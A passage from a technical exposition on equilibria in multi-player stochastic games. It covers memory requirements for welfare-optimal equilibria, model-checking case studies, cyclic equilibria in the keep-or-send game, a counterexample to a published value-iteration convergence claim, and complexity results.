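Suppose each user only wants to get through eventually. If user 1 sends first and user 2 waits until user 1 has sent, both succeed with probability 1. Nobody can do better, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the largest possible sum of success probabilities. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both users sending at the same time is not an equilibrium, because either one could raise their chance from $q$ to 1 by waiting.

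Each user may instead want to be among the first to get through. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) write this as an until objective in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*. User 1's target states are those in which user 1 has got through, and the allowed states are those in which user 2 has not. If both get through in the same step, both succeed. Sending is now better whatever the other user does. If the other user sends, sending succeeds with probability $q$ and waiting with probability 0. If the other user waits, sending succeeds for certain, while waiting risks a later collision. So both send immediately, and each succeeds with probability $q$.

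For $q = 0.3$, the total is 0.6, compared with 2 when the users take turns. If only one user sent, the total would be 1, but the silent user would gain by sending too. The two versions of the game differ only in the objective.

None of these equilibria needs memory, because the state already shows who has sent. But taking turns requires the users to agree on an order. If both run the same memoryless program, they have no exact equilibrium. If the program never sends, either user would gain by sending. If it sends with positive probability, either user would gain by waiting for the other to go first. They can come close to an equilibrium, as the runner could in the snowball game, by sending with a small probability. If $q = 0.5$ and each sends with probability 0.1 per step, each gets through with probability about 0.974, so neither can gain more than 0.026 by deviating.

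### When one player's result is settled

In the channel game, a user who has sent has no energy left and so no choices. In other games, a player whose result is settled can still act. A player $i$ with the until objective $L_i\ \mathrm{U}\ T_i$ wins on reaching a state in $T_i$ and loses on reaching a state outside both $L_i$ and $T_i$. Until one of these happens, the player's result is open.

With two players, this gives nine cases. Let $P_i(s)$ be the highest probability of success that player $i$ can have from state $s$ if both players work towards player $i$'s objective. Kwiatkowska and colleagues assign these values:

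| | Player 2 has won | Player 2 has lost | Player 2 is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has won | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | $1,\ P_2(s)$ |
| Player 1 has lost | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | $0,\ P_2(s)$ |
| Player 1 is open | $P_1(s),\ 1$ | $P_1(s),\ 0$ | solve the single-round game |

To see why, suppose that player 1 is settled and player 2 is open. Player 1 is then indifferent, like a player whose deadline has passed, and both players follow the plan that achieves $P_2(s)$. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating, because $P_2(s)$ is already the maximum. The plan is therefore an equilibrium with the largest possible total, so the welfare rule selects it.

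The switch also greatly reduces the program's computation. An indifferent player tends to create many equilibria, because any mixture of that player's actions is a best reply. In a two-by-two example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues where neither player can affect their own payoff, all nine combinations of supports contain an equilibrium. One of their larger test games, with 12 actions per player, had 523,251 equilibria, and the solver took almost two hours to list them.

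The table uses the players' status when play first reaches a state that settles someone's result. The players may not be able to tell from later states that player 1 has won, so they must remember it even without a deadline. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count this as one bit of memory, which records that the switch has happened. With a deadline, the players need this bit in addition to the step counter.

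In general, the synthesised profile has three modes: the equilibrium while neither player's result is settled, the best plan for player 1, and the best plan for player 2. If play can return to the same state after either player's result is settled, the players have to remember whose it was, which takes three memory values. One bit is enough if the state shows whose result is settled, or if the same player's result is always settled first.

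The past affects the rest of the game only through the current state and which players' results are settled. The strategies keep track of both, so after any history the players play an equilibrium of the remaining game. This kind of memory therefore does not bring back empty threats, which can prevent a strategy profile that is an equilibrium from every starting state from being subgame-perfect.

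### What the bit is worth

Player 1 drives and player 2 is a passenger. From their hotel, player 1 can drive to A, which player 1 wants to see, or to B, which player 2 wants to see. On each trip, the car arrives with probability 3/4 and then brings them back to the hotel. Otherwise it breaks down on the way and the game ends. Player 2 has no choices, and the state "hotel" doesn't show where they have been.

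Suppose player 1 has no memory and drives to A with probability $x$ each time. Player 1's probability $v$ of ever seeing A satisfies

$$v = x\cdot\tfrac34 + (1-x)\cdot\tfrac34\cdot v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{3x}{1+3x}.$$

This increases with $x$, so player 1's only best choice is $x = 1$. The only memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore to drive to A every time, with values $(3/4, 0)$. After the first visit, player 1 gains nothing from further trips to A but keeps making them until the car breaks down.

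With one bit of memory, player 1 can drive to A until player 1 has seen it and then to B. Player 1 still sees A with probability 3/4, and player 2 now sees B with probability $\frac34 \cdot \frac34 = \frac9{16}$. The values are $(3/4, 9/16)$, so their sum rises from 0.75 to about 1.31 without lowering player 1's value.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium without memory always exists here, and only the welfare-optimal one needs the bit. The equilibrium condition does not determine how helpful player 1 should be after seeing A. Player 1 can give player 2 any value from 0 to 9/16 by driving to B with a suitable probability on each later trip. Every one of these profiles is subgame-perfect, so a selection rule has to choose among them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, describe a later version of the tool that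 also offers the fairness rule from the example of the three cars. In this game, the fairness rule and the welfare rule both pick 9/16.

If player 1 accepts a small loss, randomisation can replace some of the memory. A memoryless driver who goes to A with probability 0.9 sees it with probability about 0.730 instead of 0.75, while player 2's success probability rises from 0 to about 0.231. This strategy is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.02. At $x = 1/2$, each player succeeds with probability 0.6, but player 1 could gain 0.15 by deviating. No memoryless strategy raises the sum of the two players' success probabilities above 1.2.

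The bit should record a loss as well as a win. Suppose player 1 wants to get into a club at A without ever being turned away. On each trip to A, player 1 gets in with probability 1/2 and is turned away with probability 1/4, and the car breaks down with probability 1/4. Player 1 drives to A first and succeeds with probability 1/2. If player 1 switches to B after either outcome, player 2 sees B with probability 9/16. If player 1 switches only after getting in, player 1 may keep driving to A after being turned away, risking a breakdown when the goal is already lost, and player 2's probability falls to 1/2.

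### More than two sides

When one of three players is finished, two goals remain and may conflict, whereas in a two-player game only one goal would remain. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, in presenting their multi-player algorithm, that the finished player can't drop out, because their choices still affect the others. Merging the finished player with one of the remaining players would give that remaining player an unfair advantage.

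Suppose player 1 has seen A and has fuel for one more trip. The trip to B, where player 2 wants to go, succeeds with probability 0.5, and the trip to C, where player 3 wants to go, succeeds with probability 0.9. If players 1 and 2 formed a coalition, they would drive to B. If player 1 stays separate and indifferent, both trips are equilibria and the welfare rule selects C.

The algorithm therefore tracks two sets of players: $D$, those who have reached their goal, and $E$, those who can no longer reach it. In each single-round game, a player in $D$ receives 1 and a player in $E$ receives 0, whatever anyone does. The others receive their expected value in the next state, computed with the updated sets. With $m$ sides, each of which has won, has lost or is still undecided, there are $3^m$ combinations. In $2^m$ of them every side has won or lost, which leaves at most 19 to solve per state for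 three sides and 211 for five.

The strategies need less memory than this. Whether a settled player receives 1 or 0 adds the same constant to every outcome, so it does not affect which profiles are equilibria or which equilibrium has the largest total. The players only need to remember which sides are settled. Excluding the case where all sides are settled, this takes at most $2^m - 1$ memory values, which is 7 for three sides and 31 for five. With two sides, it gives the three modes described above. With a deadline, the players also need the step counter.

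To see what this memory adds, put a third person in the car, who wants to see C, and let every trip succeed with probability 3/4 again. There is no limit on fuel. Player 1 always drives to A first, but what happens afterwards depends on the memory available:

| What player 1 remembers | What player 1 does after seeing A | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | keeps driving to A | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
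| Whether they have seen A | drives to B every time | 0.75, 0.56, 0 | 1.31 |
| Whether they have seen A | tosses a fair coin between B and C every time | 0.75, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.65 |
| Which places they have seen | drives to B, then to C | 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 1.73 |

All four profiles are subgame-perfect. With only one bit, player 1 can't tell a passenger who has seen their target from one who hasn't, but the coin makes up for much of this. The remaining difference comes from trips that lead back to a place the passenger has already seen.

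For a reward that a player collects until reaching a target, the set $D$ is enough. The stopping condition requires every player to reach their target with probability 1, so no player can lose as they could with an until objective. A player who has reached their target receives 0 in every later single-round game, and so becomes indifferent. With two sides, the profile then switches to the plan that maximises the other side's expected reward. With more than two sides, the players have to remember who has reached their target.

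If the rewards are costs, the switch works the same way, but the plan minimises the remaining player's expected cost. For example, a robot that has finished its deliveries would clear the way for a robot whose steps still add to its cost. If the first robot's position in the building doesn't show that it has finished, it needs one bit of memory to know when to clear the way.

### What the tool found

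To measure what the equilibria gain, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compare them with zero-sum strategies. They compute one side's best strategy assuming the other side will try to stop it, then work out how well the other side can do against that strategy. In every case study, at least one side does better in the equilibrium, and in all but one, nobody does worse. In that one, the gains far outweigh the losses. Without a deadline, the algorithm guarantees only ε-equilibria, but every such profile they checked was exact.

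In one case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner without a crash. A robot can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards its goal, but with probability 0.25 it moves in a neighbouring direction instead. If robot 2 might be hostile, robot 1 can guarantee success with probability 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on 10 × 10 and 0.958 on 20 × 20. In the equilibrium, both robots succeed with probability 1 on every grid of size 4 × 4 or larger, because they have enough time to avoid each other.

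A deadline makes this harder. If the robots have just enough steps, both must take the diagonal, and on a grid with an odd number of rows they are likely to crash in the middle. With slightly more time, one robot takes the diagonal while the other makes a detour. If both took the diagonal or both made a detour, either would gain by switching. As with the two senders, the equilibrium gives identical players different roles, but here their chances of success also differ. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium with the same total.

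A larger version of the channel game has three users. A message gets through with probability 0.95 if one user sends, 0.75 if two do and 0.5 if all three do. User 1 plays against a coalition of the other two, and each side wants to get a certain number of messages through. With six units of energy per user and a goal of four messages each, the model has 122,948 states and the program takes about 27 minutes. With a goal of six messages each, the model is larger (138,916 states), but the program takes less than two minutes. This is probably because a user who needs all six units to succeed has lost after a single failure, which settles results much sooner and leaves fewer single-round games.

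A third model describes Aloha, a network protocol in which a user whose message fails waits for a random time before trying again. When two users have a deadline, in equilibrium one of them first sends alone. If that fails, both send, because too little time is left to take turns. When three users minimise their expected sending time and two of them form a coalition, the coalition lets the third go first. If the third user fails and can't retry at once, the coalition sends its own messages. The expected time until all three have sent is shorter if everyone acts independently than if two of them form a coalition.

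The table gives the time the program needed to check each model, in seconds:

| Model | States | One side against the other | Equilibrium, two sides | Equilibrium, three sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 24 × 24 grid, 24 steps | 330,626 | 232 | 1,740 | – |
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid, expected number of steps | 65,026 | 104 | 3,284 | – |
| Aloha, expected sending time | 107,799 | 37 | 45 | 150 |
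| Shared channel, messages sent by a deadline | 33,886 | – | 193 (25 steps) | 6,448 (20 steps) |

Most of the computation time is spent solving single-round games, so it depends more on the number of choices than on the number of states. The Aloha model is fast for its size because its users rarely have more than one option. On the shared channel, splitting one coalition of two into independent users makes the calculation more than thirty times slower, even with fewer steps. With four independent users and 15,936 states, calculating only five steps takes about an hour.

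Some questions need more than two sides. In a protocol for sharing a secret, due to Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague, three agents each hold a share, and nobody can reconstruct the secret without all three. In each round, every agent tosses a coin that lands on heads with probability $\alpha$, and an agent who gets heads is supposed to send their share to the others. The protocol ends when everyone has the secret or when an agent fails to send a share they owed. An agent likes learning the secret but prefers that the others don't. Let $u_3$ be the agent's payoff if all three learn it, $u_1$ if only that agent does and $u_0$ if nobody does. When the other two follow the protocol, theory predicts that a selfish agent cheats only if

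$$\frac{u_1\alpha^2 + u_0(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2} > u_3.$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the probability that both other coins land on heads, in which case only the cheat learns the secret, and $(1-\alpha)^2$ is the probability that both land on tails, in which case the cheat gets nothing. For example, if $u_0 = 0$, $u_3 = 1$ and $u_1 = 2$, an agent gains by cheating when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find a threshold of 0.5 for the payoffs they use, in agreement with the theory. If one of the other agents is unreliable, the threshold falls to 0.4. With three selfish agents and at most ten rounds, the model has 17,017 states, and the program takes 96 seconds. When the number of rounds is limited, an agent can also gain by cheating when $\alpha$ is only 0.3, but if some agents always follow the protocol, this incentive disappears as the limit grows.

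## Keep or send: rewards collected until the game stops

Two neighbours share a machine. In each round, whoever has it either keeps it for another round or sends it next door. The rewards depend on where the machine is and on what its holder does:

| State | Holder's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 has the machine) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
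| 2 (player 2 has the machine) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers come from *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005). The game is turn-based and deterministic, and it has no deadline. Both players use a discount factor of 3/4 per round, so a reward of 1 in every round is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$.

The discount can also represent a risk that the game ends. Suppose that rewards keep their full size but the machine breaks down for good with probability 1/4 after each round. A reward $t$ rounds away then arrives with probability $(3/4)^t$, so every player's expected total is the same as before. The broken state is now the target, and the players collect rewards until they reach it. They reach it with probability 1 whatever they do, so this is a stopping game. It lasts four rounds on average.

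### Every deterministic plan gives somebody a reason to change

With one fixed choice per state, there are only four memoryless profiles. In each of them, one player gains by switching:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | player 1, by sending | 4 → 9 |
| sends | keeps | player 2, by sending | 4 → 5.14 |
| sends | sends | player 1, by keeping | 0 → 4 |
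| keeps | sends | player 2, by keeping | 0 → 4 |

The values are for the player who switches, who starts with the machine. In the first row, player 1 gives up a reward of 1 per round to get 3 per round from the next round on, which is worth $\tfrac34 \times 12 = 9$. In the second row, player 2 gives up 1 per round to get 3 in every second round, each time player 1 sends the machine back, which is worth $\tfrac34 \times 3/(1-\tfrac9{16}) = 36/7 \approx 5.14$.

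The four switches form a loop. If player 2 keeps, player 1 wants to send, and if player 1 sends, player 2 wants to send. If player 2 sends, player 1 wants to keep, and if player 1 keeps, player 2 wants to keep. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They note that the need for randomisation is surprising. In rock-paper-scissors a player randomises to hide a move, but in this game each player sees every move before replying.

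### The memoryless equilibrium

Suppose player 1 sends with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1. Each player must then be indifferent between keeping and sending.

Write $V_1(s)$ for player 1's value in state $s$. Keeping forever is one of player 1's best replies, so $V_1(1) = 4$. Sending must be worth the same, so $\tfrac34 V_1(2) = 4$ and $V_1(2) = 16/3$. Only player 2's behaviour can bring $V_1(2)$ to that number:

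$$V_1(2) = (1-q)\left(3 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}\right) + q\cdot\tfrac34\cdot 4 = 7 - 4q = \tfrac{16}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

In the same way, player 2's value must be 4 in state 2 and 16/3 in state 1, which determines player 1's probability:

$$V_2(1) = (1-p)\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3} + p\left(3 + \tfrac34\cdot 4\right) = 4 + 2p = \tfrac{16}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac23.$$

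No other memoryless equilibrium exists. If either player chose one action with certainty, the other would strictly prefer one action, so both would play deterministically, which the table above rules out.

Player 2 randomises to control what player 1 expects to gain from sending the machine. If player 2 always kept it, sending would be too attractive to player 1, and if player 2 always returned it, sending would be worthless. Returning it with probability 5/12 makes player 1 indifferent between keeping and sending.

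Many learning programs store a Q-value for each action, which is the player's value from taking that action now and following the current profile afterwards. Q-values alone are not enough to work out the equilibrium probabilities. In the equilibrium, player 1's Q-values in state 1 are 4 for keeping and 4 for sending, and those in state 2 are 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. Suppose two of player 1's rewards rise by 1/4, so that player 1 gets 1/4 for sending and 13/4 whenever player 2 keeps. In the new equilibrium player 2 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, and $V_1(2)$ falls to 5. Every Q-value stays the same, because sending is worth $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot 5 = 4$ to player 1, and player 2's keeping gives player 1 $\tfrac{13}{4} + \tfrac34\cdot 5 = 7$. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this kind there is another with the same Q-values but different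 equilibrium probabilities.

### Value iteration goes round in a circle

Value iteration does not converge in the keep-or-send game. It always converges in zero-sum reachability games, where Grobelna and colleagues dealt with how to know when to stop.

Start with values of 0 and let the holder choose the better action in each state:

| Steps left | Player 1 | Player 2 | Values in state 1 | Values in state 2 |
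|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | sends | keeps | 2.25, 3.75 | 5.25, 1.75 |
| 3 | sends | sends | 3.94, 4.31 | 1.69, 2.81 |
| 4 | keeps | sends | 3.95, 3.23 | 2.95, 3.23 |
| 5 | keeps | keeps | 3.96, 2.43 | 5.21, 3.43 |
| 6 | keeps | keeps | 3.97, 1.82 | 6.91, 3.57 |
| 7 | sends | keeps | 5.18, 5.68 | 8.18, 3.68 |

From the second row on, the choices repeat every five steps. We can show that they do so forever by tracking how each player's value differs between the two states. Let $d_1 = V_1(2) - V_1(1)$ be what player 1 would gain if the machine were next door, and let $d_2 = V_2(1) - V_2(2)$ be the same for player 2. Player 1 sends when $\tfrac34 V_1(2) > 1 + \tfrac34 V_1(1)$, which means $d_1 > 4/3$. Player 2 sends when $d_2 > 4/3$.

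After a step in which player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 1's new values are $\tfrac34 V_1(2)$ and $3 + \tfrac34 V_1(2)$, so $d_1 = 3$ whatever the old values were. Player 2's new values are $3 + \tfrac34 V_2(2)$ and $1 + \tfrac34 V_2(2)$, so $d_2 = 2$. The rest follows from these two numbers:

| Choices in this step | $d_1$ afterwards | $d_2$ afterwards | Choices in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
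| send, keep | 3 | 2 | send, send |
| send, send | −2.25 | 1.5 | keep, send |
| keep, send | −1 | 0 | keep, keep |
| keep, keep | 1.25 | −1 | keep, keep |
| keep, keep | 2.94 | −1.75 | send, keep |

The last row leads back to the first. No difference equals 4/3, so the holder is never indifferent and each step has only one equilibrium to select. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore prove that, with these starting values, no selection rule makes value iteration converge to the memoryless equilibrium.

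### Playing the circle

The circle is itself a solution. Value iteration works backwards in time, so the players have to carry out the choices in reverse order. They need a clock that counts from 1 to 5 and starts again:

| Clock | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Values in state 1 | Values in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 5.19, 2.62 | 8.13, 4.37 |
| 2 | keeps | keeps | 5.59, 3.49 | 6.84, 4.49 |
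| 3 | keeps | sends | 6.12, 4.66 | 5.12, 4.66 |
| 4 | sends | sends | 6.82, 6.21 | 4.57, 4.71 |
| 5 | sends | keeps | 6.10, 6.28 | 9.10, 4.28 |

The iteration approaches these values at each point of the circle. Wherever play starts, it soon settles into a repeating five-round cycle. Player 1 sends the machine at 4, and player 2 keeps it at 5, 1 and 2 and returns it at 3. In each cycle, player 1 earns 9 and player 2 earns 6.

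Player 2 returns the machine at 3 because player 1 will send it back at once, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Returning it a round earlier would be a mistake, since player 1 would then keep it for a round. Player 1 sends at 4 because player 2 will then keep the machine for three rounds, each worth 3 to player 1.

In every state and at every clock time, the holder's prescribed choice is strictly better than the alternative, and the narrowest margin is 1/16, for player 1 at clock time 1. So no player can gain by deviating once or, by the one-shot deviation principle, by deviating for finitely many rounds. Infinitely long deviations don't help either. The far future hardly matters because the game has probably stopped by then, so a profitable deviation would still be profitable if the player gave it up after enough rounds. The profile is therefore a deterministic subgame-perfect equilibrium.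 The players react only to the state and the clock, not to earlier choices. Zinkevich and colleagues call an equilibrium that repeats a finite list of memoryless profiles a cyclic equilibrium.

The same game has a memoryless equilibrium that needs randomisation and a deterministic one that needs five memory values. A holder's expected reward is exactly 4 in the memoryless equilibrium and at least 4.28 in the deterministic one. The players' expected rewards sum to $28/3 \approx 9.33$ in the memoryless equilibrium. In the deterministic one, the sum in state 1 ranges from 7.81 to 13.03, depending on the starting memory value. Some three-player games have only equilibria that keep track of time.

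### A convergence claim that fails

In their 2020 verification paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that value iteration converges for two sides with different goals if the game meets their stopping condition. They also state that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the strategies from the last step form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium once the algorithm has run for long enough. The keep-or-send game contradicts both statements:

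1. Both players collect rewards until the machine breaks down, and it breaks down with probability 1 under every profile. The game therefore meets the condition for rewards collected until a target.
2. The algorithm starts with values of 0. In each step it adds the immediate reward to 3/4 of the value of the next state, since the broken state is worth 0. It therefore computes exactly the numbers in the value iteration table above.
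3. Only one player has a choice in each state and that player is never indifferent, so each single-round game has one equilibrium. The welfare rule has to select it.
4. The values never settle. Their sum, which the algorithm checks for convergence, doesn't settle either. In state 1 it keeps moving between about 7.8 and 13.0.
5. If the algorithm stops anyway, the choices from its last step form one of the four deterministic memoryless profiles. In each of these, some player can gain at least $8/7 \approx 1.14$, so none is an ε-equilibrium for a smaller ε.

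The extra bit of memory from the two-sender games doesn't help, because both players reach their target at the same moment.

The proof has a gap where it moves from payoffs to equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that as the number of steps $n$ grows, the payoffs of every profile approach those of the endless game, equally fast for all profiles. They conclude that the equilibrium values converge too. This does not follow, because an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can change which profile is an equilibrium. Suppose that in the $n$th game a single player chooses left or right. Right gives everybody 0. Left gives the player $(-1)^n/n$ and a bystander 1. The payoffs converge, but the player goes left when $n$ is even and right when $n$ is odd, so the sum of the two equilibrium payoffs alternates between about 1 and 0 and does not converge.

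Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a similar result exists for discounted games, citing a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. In discounted games, the equilibria of ever longer games need not converge, but if some of them approach a limit, that limit is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game. There may be several limits, and the keep-or-send game has five, one for each time the clock can start.

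The failure does not depend on rewards or on the absence of a deterministic equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues themselves give an example of oscillating values in a game that violates their condition. In terms of a raffle, two players hold a ticket in turn. The holder can use it, and then wins with probability 1/4 while the other player wins with probability 3/4, or the holder can pass it on. Since they could pass it back and forth forever, this isn't a stopping game. It becomes one if the ticket gets lost with probability 0.1 whenever somebody passes it, and the values still oscillate:

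- With one step left, passing is worthless, so the holder uses the ticket. The holder wins with probability 0.25 and the other player with 0.75.
- With two steps left, passing is worth $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$ to the holder, who therefore passes. The other player is left with $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$.
- With three steps left, passing is worth only $0.9 \times 0.225 \approx 0.20$, so the holder uses the ticket, and the values are the same as with one step left.

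The sum alternates between 1 and 0.9. This game has deterministic memoryless equilibria, in which one player always uses the ticket and the other always passes it. Value iteration does not find them because it assigns both players the same choice in each step.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues make the same convergence claim, under a similar condition, in their paper on games with more than two sides. Santos, one of the co-authors, also uses value iteration for these stopping games in the doctoral thesis *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (2020).

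The algorithm is still useful when its values settle. Zinkevich and colleagues show that if the values of two successive steps differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating from the memoryless profile of the last step. For $\gamma = 3/4$ this bound is $3\varepsilon$. If the values instead differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from those $k$ steps earlier, the bound for the resulting cycle of length $k$ is $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$. Discounting provides the guarantee that was missing in the snowball game.

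A user can also test a memoryless profile directly by fixing one player's strategy and computing the other's best response. Every profile that Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked in their case studies was exact, so the error in the theorem need not have affected those results.

### Why a memoryless equilibrium exists anyway

Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees a memoryless equilibrium in every discounted game, including those where value iteration runs in circles. A proof with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem has five steps:

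1. Take the set of all memoryless profiles. In the keep-or-send game, each profile is a pair $(p, q)$ of sending probabilities, so the set is a square.
2. For each profile $\pi$, compute every player's value $V_i(s)$ in every state. The values solve a system of linear equations, which has exactly one solution because of the discount, and they change continuously with the profile.
3. For each player $i$, state $s$ and action $a$, compute the gain from taking $a$ once and then returning to the profile: $g_i(s,a) = \max\big(0,\ Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)\big)$.
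4. Shift probability towards the actions that would gain, using the formula

$$\pi_i'(s)(a) = \frac{\pi_i(s)(a) + g_i(s,a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(s,b)}.$$

5. This rule is continuous and turns each memoryless profile into another. By Brouwer's theorem, it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In that profile, the value $V_i(s)$ is an average of the Q-values of the actions that the player uses, so at least one of these has a Q-value no higher than $V_i(s)$ and a gain of 0. Its probability stays the same only if the denominator is 1, which means that all the gains in that state are 0.

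So no player gains from a single change, and longer deviations don't help either, for the same reason as in the cyclic equilibrium. The profile is therefore an equilibrium after every history.

If both neighbours always keep the machine, the rule moves the profile from $(0, 0)$ to $(5/6, 0)$, since player 1 would gain 5 by sending and player 2 would gain nothing. The rule leaves only the profile $(2/3, 5/12)$ unchanged. The proof doesn't show that applying the rule repeatedly leads there. Brouwer's theorem shows that an unchanged profile exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it.

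The argument also works for stopping games with reachability or until objectives, because the values are again continuous. Exact equilibria therefore exist under the stopping condition of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who called the existence of such equilibria an open problem for objectives without a deadline. This holds even if the players have different targets. A player who has finished is indifferent, so a memoryless equilibrium still exists, and the one-bit switch only raises the total.

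The proof fails at the second step in the snowball game. Against a thrower who always waits, the runner gets home with probability 1 for any positive probability of running, and with probability 0 if the runner never runs. The value jumps when the probability of running reaches 0, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

### How often value iteration fails

Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on randomly generated games. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each action led to a random next state, and the discount was 0.75. They ran 1,000 steps and counted the values as settled if they differed by at most 0.0001 between the last two steps.

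For two-player turn-based games, they generated 1,000 games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Among the games where value iteration did not settle, 48 percent had no deterministic memoryless equilibrium, and these made up as much as 5 percent of the games generated. The other 52 percent had one that value iteration missed, as in the ticket game. If the players may use a clock, value iteration is almost always enough, because it settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99 percent of the games.

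They also generated games with simultaneous moves and tried to solve them with eight versions of value iteration, most of which select a correlated equilibrium in every step. In 26 percent of the games with 10 states and 3 actions per player, none of the eight settled on a memoryless equilibrium. The version that maximises the total payoff found a cycle about 99 percent of the time. Random games may not resemble real systems, but cycling is plausible in larger games too because, as Zinkevich and colleagues point out, a game with more states is more likely to have some part that makes the values cycle.

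Learning programs face the same difficulty. Each program commonly treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this is correct while the others are fixed but fails when all of them are learning. In the keep-or-send game, each neighbour has a deterministic, memoryless best reply to any fixed memoryless strategy of the other, but if both keep switching to their best replies, they cycle through the same strategies forever.

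Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, tried a gentler method on a game of this type, in which player 1 also sends with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Each player runs a separate no-regret algorithm in each state, which adjusts its probabilities gradually so that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed action would have done. For two of the six algorithms they tried, the current probabilities settled at the memoryless equilibrium. These were a new variant of regret matching and an "optimistic" algorithm that gives extra weight to the latest result. The optimistic algorithm's probabilities settled when it counted that result four times or more, but not when it counted it twice.

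The other four algorithms kept cycling. Their average Q-values approached those of the equilibrium, but their average probabilities settled at the wrong values. This can happen because the right Q-values are compatible with several different probabilities. Kash and colleagues have no proof that their two successful algorithms always work in games, because their theorems cover essentially a single learner in a fixed environment.

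### The cost of doing without a clock

There is probably no fast algorithm that always finds a memoryless equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that the problem is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns, with a constant discount and a constant margin of error. PPAD is a class of problems for which arguments like Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantee a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single-round game is among the hardest problems in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these hardest problems.

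For turn-based games, the difficulty comes entirely from the ban on counting steps. With a counter, the players can solve the game backwards from a distant step and follow the recorded choices. In the keep-or-send game, 25 steps are enough for an error below 0.01, since no player can expect more than $(3/4)^{25} \times 12 \approx 0.009$ from later play. The calculation takes 50 comparisons of two numbers. The result is an ε-equilibrium from the start of the game, but not necessarily a subgame-perfect one, because the players have no calculated choices to follow if the machine is still working after 25 rounds. A cyclic equilibrium avoids this problem because its counter restarts after each cycle.

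Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, prove a related result for stopping games in which each player's payoff depends only on the final state. Suppose $N$ states are not final and $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability. Whatever the players do, the probability that play is still going after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-p^N)^k$. Players can therefore follow any Nash equilibrium for long enough and then switch to memoryless strategies, with only slight changes to the payoffs and incentives. For example, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, $N = 2$ and $p = 1/4$, then 116 steps are enough for an error of 0.1. The number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

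Henzinger and Thejaswini use this to decide approximately whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. They work with the set of everything that the players could achieve, whereas value iteration keeps one pair of values per state and discards all the other equilibria. They describe a profile by two numbers per player, the expected payoff and the most that this player could get by deviating. These numbers are enough to tell whether the profile is an ε-equilibrium. They divide the space of these numbers into small cubes and work backwards, recording for each state which cubes some profile can reach.

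This takes exponential time in the worst case, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even for turn-based games. The exact version is undecidable. No algorithm can tell for every stopping game with ten players whether it has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in the given range, and the same is true for subgame-perfect equilibria. Allowing only memoryless strategies makes the exact question decidable, because a memoryless profile is a finite list of probabilities, and polynomial space is then enough. But the answer may be "no" when players with a clock could reach the payoffs. In the keep-or-send game, for example, no memoryless equilibrium gives both players more than 6 from state 1, while the cycle that starts at clock time 4 gives them 6.82 and 6.21.

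## Six players in a ring: turn-based games without chance

The keep-or-send game had rewards of different sizes, and its two neighbours had to randomise if they had no clock, even though they saw every move. Alluwaym and colleagues show that memoryless players may have to randomise even in games without chance where each player either wins or loses.

Six players, a to f, stand in a ring and pass a token forever. Whoever has it chooses which of their two neighbours gets it next. A player's neighbourhood is the player and their two neighbours. Players a, c and e want the token to leave their neighbourhood, which is a reachability objective. Players b, d and f want it to stay in theirs forever, which is a safety objective.

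| Player | Neighbourhood | Wins if the token |
|---|---|---|
| a | f, a, b | reaches c, d or e |
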